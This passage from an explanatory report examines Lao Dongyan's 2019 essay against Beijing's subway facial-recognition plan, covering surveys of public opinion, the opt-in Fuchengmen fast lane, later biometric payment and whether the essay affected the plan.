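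Lao argues that the law should forbid some technologies outright, such as implanting gene-edited human embryos, and allow others, such as self-driving cars, if they follow the rules. She puts facial recognition in a third group, which the law should prohibit in principle and permit by exception. Under that approach, the subway operator would have to justify its cameras before installing them, and passengers would not have to prove that the cameras had harmed them.

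Lao overstates part of her argument. She describes technology as alive and able to create itself, which is hard to reconcile with her criticism of the companies and officials who promote it. The knife comparison is also partly right, since unlocking a phone with its owner's face is very different from searching a crowd. But people decide to search the crowd, and choose which passengers to put on the list, when they design the system, before any guard can use it well or badly.

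## Readership, responses and what became of the plan

### How far the essay travelled

China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, calls Lao's essay "widely-shared" but gives no number of views, and there is no reliable count. Lao had more than 400,000 followers on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, by September 2022, according to Chen's *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*. That figure is a poor guide to her audience in 2019, because by 2022 she was also well known for criticising abuses of Covid restrictions.

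The essay may not have been central to the Chinese debate at first. On 19 November 2019, Inquirer carried a long China Daily article about the national argument over facial recognition. It mentioned the Beijing subway and quoted a legal researcher, a practising lawyer, a legislator and Guo Bing, but didn't mention Lao. She became more prominent over the following year. By her December 2020 interview, she had led a group of homeowners against compulsory face scans at their housing compound's gate.

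Outside China, Torkington recommended Jeffrey Ding's translation to technology readers on 10 December 2019, praising its "great rebuttals to common objections". Boing Boing picked it up from that recommendation the same day. The China Project and Asia Times also quoted the translation.

Boing Boing's writer was struck by how strongly Lao seemed to expect the Chinese state to respect the rule of law and proportionality. That may read too much into her closing request, since she could ask the legislature to do its job without expecting it to. CCAS, the Indian research centre, noted that Lao was one of nearly 300 Tsinghua staff and students who signed a letter supporting Xu Zhangrun, a professor the university had suspended for criticising the Communist Party.

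There is no known reply to the essay from Zhan, the subway company, the city government or the NPC Standing Committee, and no record that censors deleted the essay. Censors did delete some of Lao's later posts about surveillance and the pandemic, and somebody emptied her Weibo account in September 2022 for unclear reasons, but those events are not evidence of how the authorities treated her in 2019.

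### What the public thought

The main evidence on Chinese opinion at the time is a survey by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, a think tank affiliated with the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. The center questioned 6,152 people in October and November 2019 and published the results in early December. The survey is believed to be the first major study of Chinese opinion on the technology, according to *Opposition to Facial Recognition Technology Grows* (Mo, 2019). According to Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*, the questions covered transport hubs, schools, housing complexes and shopping malls, so the answers are about facial recognition in general, not Zhan's plan.

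Reports disagree about the most quoted result, that 74 per cent of respondents wanted traditional identification. Asia Times says that they wanted to use traditional identity cards, while the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *CHINA-AI*, summarising a BBC Chinese report, says that they wanted to choose between facial recognition and traditional methods. A wish for choice fits the other answers better. Borak's *Nearly 80% of people in China worry about facial recognition data leaks* reports that between 60 and 70 per cent of respondents agreed that facial recognition was convenient and made places safer, and that fewer than 44 per cent thought it should be restricted.

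Respondents worried most about leaks, which 79 per cent feared. Sixty-five per cent worried about deepfakes (convincing fake images or videos of a person), and 57 per cent about someone recording their whereabouts. About 83 per cent wanted a way to see or delete their data. None of the reported answers is about abuse by public authorities, Lao's greater fear, so the published results don't show how many respondents shared it.

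The survey is also limited because Nandu used an online questionnaire, which would miss people who rarely go online. If people chose whether to take part, those who worry about privacy may have been more likely to respond. The 74 per cent figure could then be off by more than about one percentage point, the margin of error for a random sample of this size.

The survey can't show whether the essay changed anyone's mind either. Nandu began collecting answers in October, Lao posted the essay on 31 October, and the published figures don't separate answers given before the essay from those given after it.

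A smaller survey from January 2021 suggests that people's objections depended heavily on the setting. The Beijing News Think Tank asked 1,515 anonymous residents of China where they opposed facial recognition. According to Borak, in *Facial recognition is used in China for everything*, about 87 per cent opposed it in commercial areas and 69 per cent at the entrances to residential areas, but only 43 to 52 per cent in places such as hospitals, schools and offices. A subway operator that called its cameras a security measure might therefore have met less resistance than a shop.

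### The gate at Fuchengmen

About four weeks after Lao's essay, Fuchengmen station in western Beijing was promoting a face recognition gate. It differed from Zhan's plan in one basic respect, because passengers had to sign up for it. Much of the confusion about what happened to the plan comes from treating three different systems as one:

| System | Who takes part | What the scan decides | Known use in Beijing |
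|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger sorting | Everyone who enters | How closely guards check the passenger | Announced in October 2019; no station identified |
| Fast lane | Passengers who apply | Whether the passenger may skip the ordinary check | Fuchengmen, from 2019 |
| Biometric payment | Passengers who register | Whose account pays the fare | Palm scans on the Daxing Airport Express, from 2023 |

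Some reports from late 2019 give the impression that compulsory sorting had already begun. Comparitech, as quoted by Asia Times, said that Beijing was "trialing" facial recognition at subway checkpoints to divide travellers into groups. The China Daily article in Inquirer said that the subway authorities were testing a system in preparation for introducing it. Neither names a station, and they may have been describing Zhan's announcement or early work on the Fuchengmen gate.

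*Beijing Subway introduces facial recognition system for security checks*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, describes how the gate worked at first. Passengers who had registered with a QR code could use it during rush hour, when the system matched their faces to a database. Guards still checked any bag larger than a sheet of A4 paper. Beijing Ruubypay Science and Technology was promoting the service.

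By March 2021 there were further conditions for joining, or at least fuller reports of them. Applicants needed a good credit record and had to have used the subway more than ten times, according to Global Times' *Honest passengers first! Beijing subway trial of credit-based fast entry system* (2021). The credit record covered eating on trains, carrying prohibited items and similar behaviour on other public transport. Applicants scanned their faces and applied for approval through Yitongxing, a phone app, so people without a smartphone presumably could not join.

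These conditions would do little to keep out an attacker. Someone who enters the subway twice each working day passes the ten-trip threshold on the sixth day, and a knife fits into a bag smaller than A4. The gate might still deter someone who doesn't want to give their name, but the main benefit is convenience for regular commuters.

Xie Zhengguang, the subway company's general manager, probably proposed a white list in October 2019. The Fuchengmen gate is closer to that proposal than to Zhan's plan to sort all passengers. Passengers who did not apply still went through the ordinary bag check.

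Feng Yi, a 25-year-old commuter in Zhengzhou, was uneasy about facial recognition even though paying by face was optional there. He told China Daily that he did not know why the company was using his facial details or whether they would leak. He accepted facial recognition in police investigations because he knew its purpose. Others in the same article liked the convenience. Li Ya, a Beijing lawyer, said facial recognition was undeniably fast in security checks, but he also wanted rules for its use.

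### The 2021 proposal to expand the fast lane

According to a March 2021 municipal report on Beijing's traffic, the subway was expected to try credit-based entry at several stations. Global Times found that Fuchengmen was still the only station using it. An anonymous member of the subway's publicity department told the newspaper that the system was still being discussed and tested. This comment, which was not a response to Lao, is the closest thing to an official statement on the scheme's progress.

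The scheme's supporters thought it would shorten queues and encourage good behaviour. Xie Yongjiang, an internet law researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said it did not abuse big data or social credit, and that pilot projects were worth encouraging. Wang Jianjin, a member of a national political advisory body, had suggested a white list of people who would face only random checks or none, and a system for disciplining dishonest behaviour.

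Xie Yongjiang thought that large-scale use might be improper because the databases were incomplete and many departments couldn't share them. Zhu Tao, a professor at the Beijing University of Technology, doubted for a similar reason that the scheme could cover the whole network. He was also concerned about data sharing. The operator would need to link more records to make the system work, but doing so would put more people's data at risk.

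Guangzhou's subway had gone further. It began testing a similar fast lane in 2018, and the Ministry of Public Security authorised it to access passengers' information for the checks. Beijing's operator may have needed comparable permission to expand, though there is no public evidence that it requested it or was refused.

### Lao's five stations and the subway today

In a Weibo post of 29 January 2022, Lao claimed that the authorities had shelved the plan but then quietly introduced facial recognition at five stations. The post disappeared within 20 minutes. According to the English summary by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, she expected a full rollout soon and said facial recognition was also spreading through housing compounds, schools and shopping malls "under the banner of epidemic prevention and control".

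Lao's claim about five stations has no known independent confirmation, and she did not name them in the passages that the summary translates. It is also unclear whether she meant fast lanes, payment gates or something compulsory. Her number is plausible if she meant fast lanes, since the city had said the previous March that it expected trials at several stations. Her word "quietly" is harder to accept on that reading, because a municipal report had mentioned the trials and a state newspaper had covered them. But passengers who read neither might well have learned of a new gate only when they reached it.

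Four months later, Beijing connected passengers' identities to their journeys in a different way, by linking public transport ticketing to the Covid health code, a phone app that people had to show to enter public places. Lao warned that this gave the authorities instant access to people's identities, whereabouts and social connections, as Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reported. Because the ticketing link could identify passengers without a camera at the entrance, part of what worried Lao in 2019, a record tying named people to their movements, could arrive without Zhan's plan.

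Palm payment followed in May 2023 on the Daxing Airport Express, which serves one of Beijing's airports. Passengers register at a ticket machine and authorise the service through WeChat, and the gate then reads their palm print and veins and charges their account. China Daily's *Beijing pilots palm-print subway ticket* (2023) says the system uses data masking and encryption. A leak of this biometric data could still do lasting harm, but the system plays no part in deciding who gets searched, and a palm is much harder than a face to scan without the passenger's knowledge.

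The city has since found ways to move people faster without identifying them. When Fengtai railway station opened in 2022, passengers changing from trains there to subway Line 10 no longer had to pass a second security check, according to the Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's report on its work that year, *市交通委 2022 年度工作总结*. In 2025 the subway rearranged equipment at five busy stations. At one of them, Wangfujing, it changed the routes in and out, moved eight ticket machines and added two sets of entrance channels. This raised the station's entry capacity by 40 per cent, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Targeted Measures Taken* (2025). These five stations have no known connection to the five in Lao's post.

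The Wangfujing result supports Lao's argument about proportionality, because a change of layout relieved some of the crowding that Zhan had used to justify face scans. But rearranging machines may not work as well at every station. A cramped station may have no room for another entrance channel, and a wider entrance doesn't help if the delay is at the X-ray machine.

Chinese researchers are still working on sorting passengers. In 2025, Lin and colleagues proposed a system that combines "intelligent passenger credit evaluation" with real-time identity checks and software that recognises prohibited items. They describe demonstration projects for urban rail, but their summary does not mention Beijing. As of late 2026, there is no reliable public count of Beijing stations with a face-based fast lane, and no confirmed case of the subway using facial recognition to sort everyone who enters.

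### Did the essay change the plan?

Lao's 2022 post is the main evidence that opposition stopped the original plan. She followed the issue closely and was in a good position to judge, but she was also one of the opponents, and the translated post cites no official document or source inside the subway. She credited public opposition in general and described her own work on facial recognition as part of an effort shared with colleagues in law and the media.

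That opposition had started before her essay. In late August 2019 many people objected to the terms of Zao, an app that put users' faces into film scenes and claimed permanent rights over their images. Guo Bing filed his lawsuit three days before Lao posted. By December, Mo was reporting that building managers in Shanghai had quietly put facial recognition cameras in lifts, and that students had tampered with cameras in their classrooms. In 2020 Hangzhou's government proposed banning facial recognition in residential areas. An artist in Beijing, Deng Yufeng, led volunteers along a 0.7-mile route, crouching and ducking to avoid 89 security cameras, according to Freedom House's *2021 Censorship Predictions, Facial Recognition Pushback, Hong Kong Media Arrests* (2020).

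It is hard to separate the essay's effect from all this. The timing is little help, because the voluntary gate at Fuchengmen appeared so soon after the essay that its promoters had probably begun preparing it earlier. Officials could have made a planned compulsory gate voluntary at short notice, perhaps by changing who was allowed to use it, but there is no evidence that they did.

Public unease did not stop other compulsory face scans. From December 2019, anyone in China registering a new mobile phone number had to scan their face. The subway plan may have been easier to drop because a city transport body had proposed it without setting a start date, so officials could let it lapse without announcing that they had abandoned it.

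Several practical problems could have produced the same result. One is the cost of equipping 394 stations, though its importance is hard to judge because no budget for the plan is public. The data problems that Zhu and Xie Yongjiang described in 2021 are better documented. They were discussing credit-based entry, but sorting every passenger would have required even more records, including records of people who had never applied to join.

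The pandemic is a less convincing explanation for the whole delay. It began soon after the announcement, and masks would have been a problem because, according to Asia Times, the original plan required passengers to take them off for the scan. Fewer passengers would also have meant shorter queues. But companies' software soon got better at recognising masked faces, and the pandemic helped facial recognition spread to housing compounds. The pandemic could have delayed the subway's plan in early 2020 and made a later version easier to introduce.

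Lao's request for legislation had a clearer outcome, but that also owed little to the essay. In March 2019, more than seven months before she wrote it, a spokesman for the National People's Congress had said government departments and agencies were drafting a law on personal information. The essay may have strengthened the case for including rules on cameras in what became the Personal Information Protection Law, though no known drafting record mentions it.

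The essay probably added to the pressure on the subway. It gave opponents a legal argument against a particular plan when much of the public debate was about apps and leaks. If officials dropped compulsory sorting because of public opposition, as Lao believed, her essay likely contributed to the decision. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the plan would have gone ahead without her essay.
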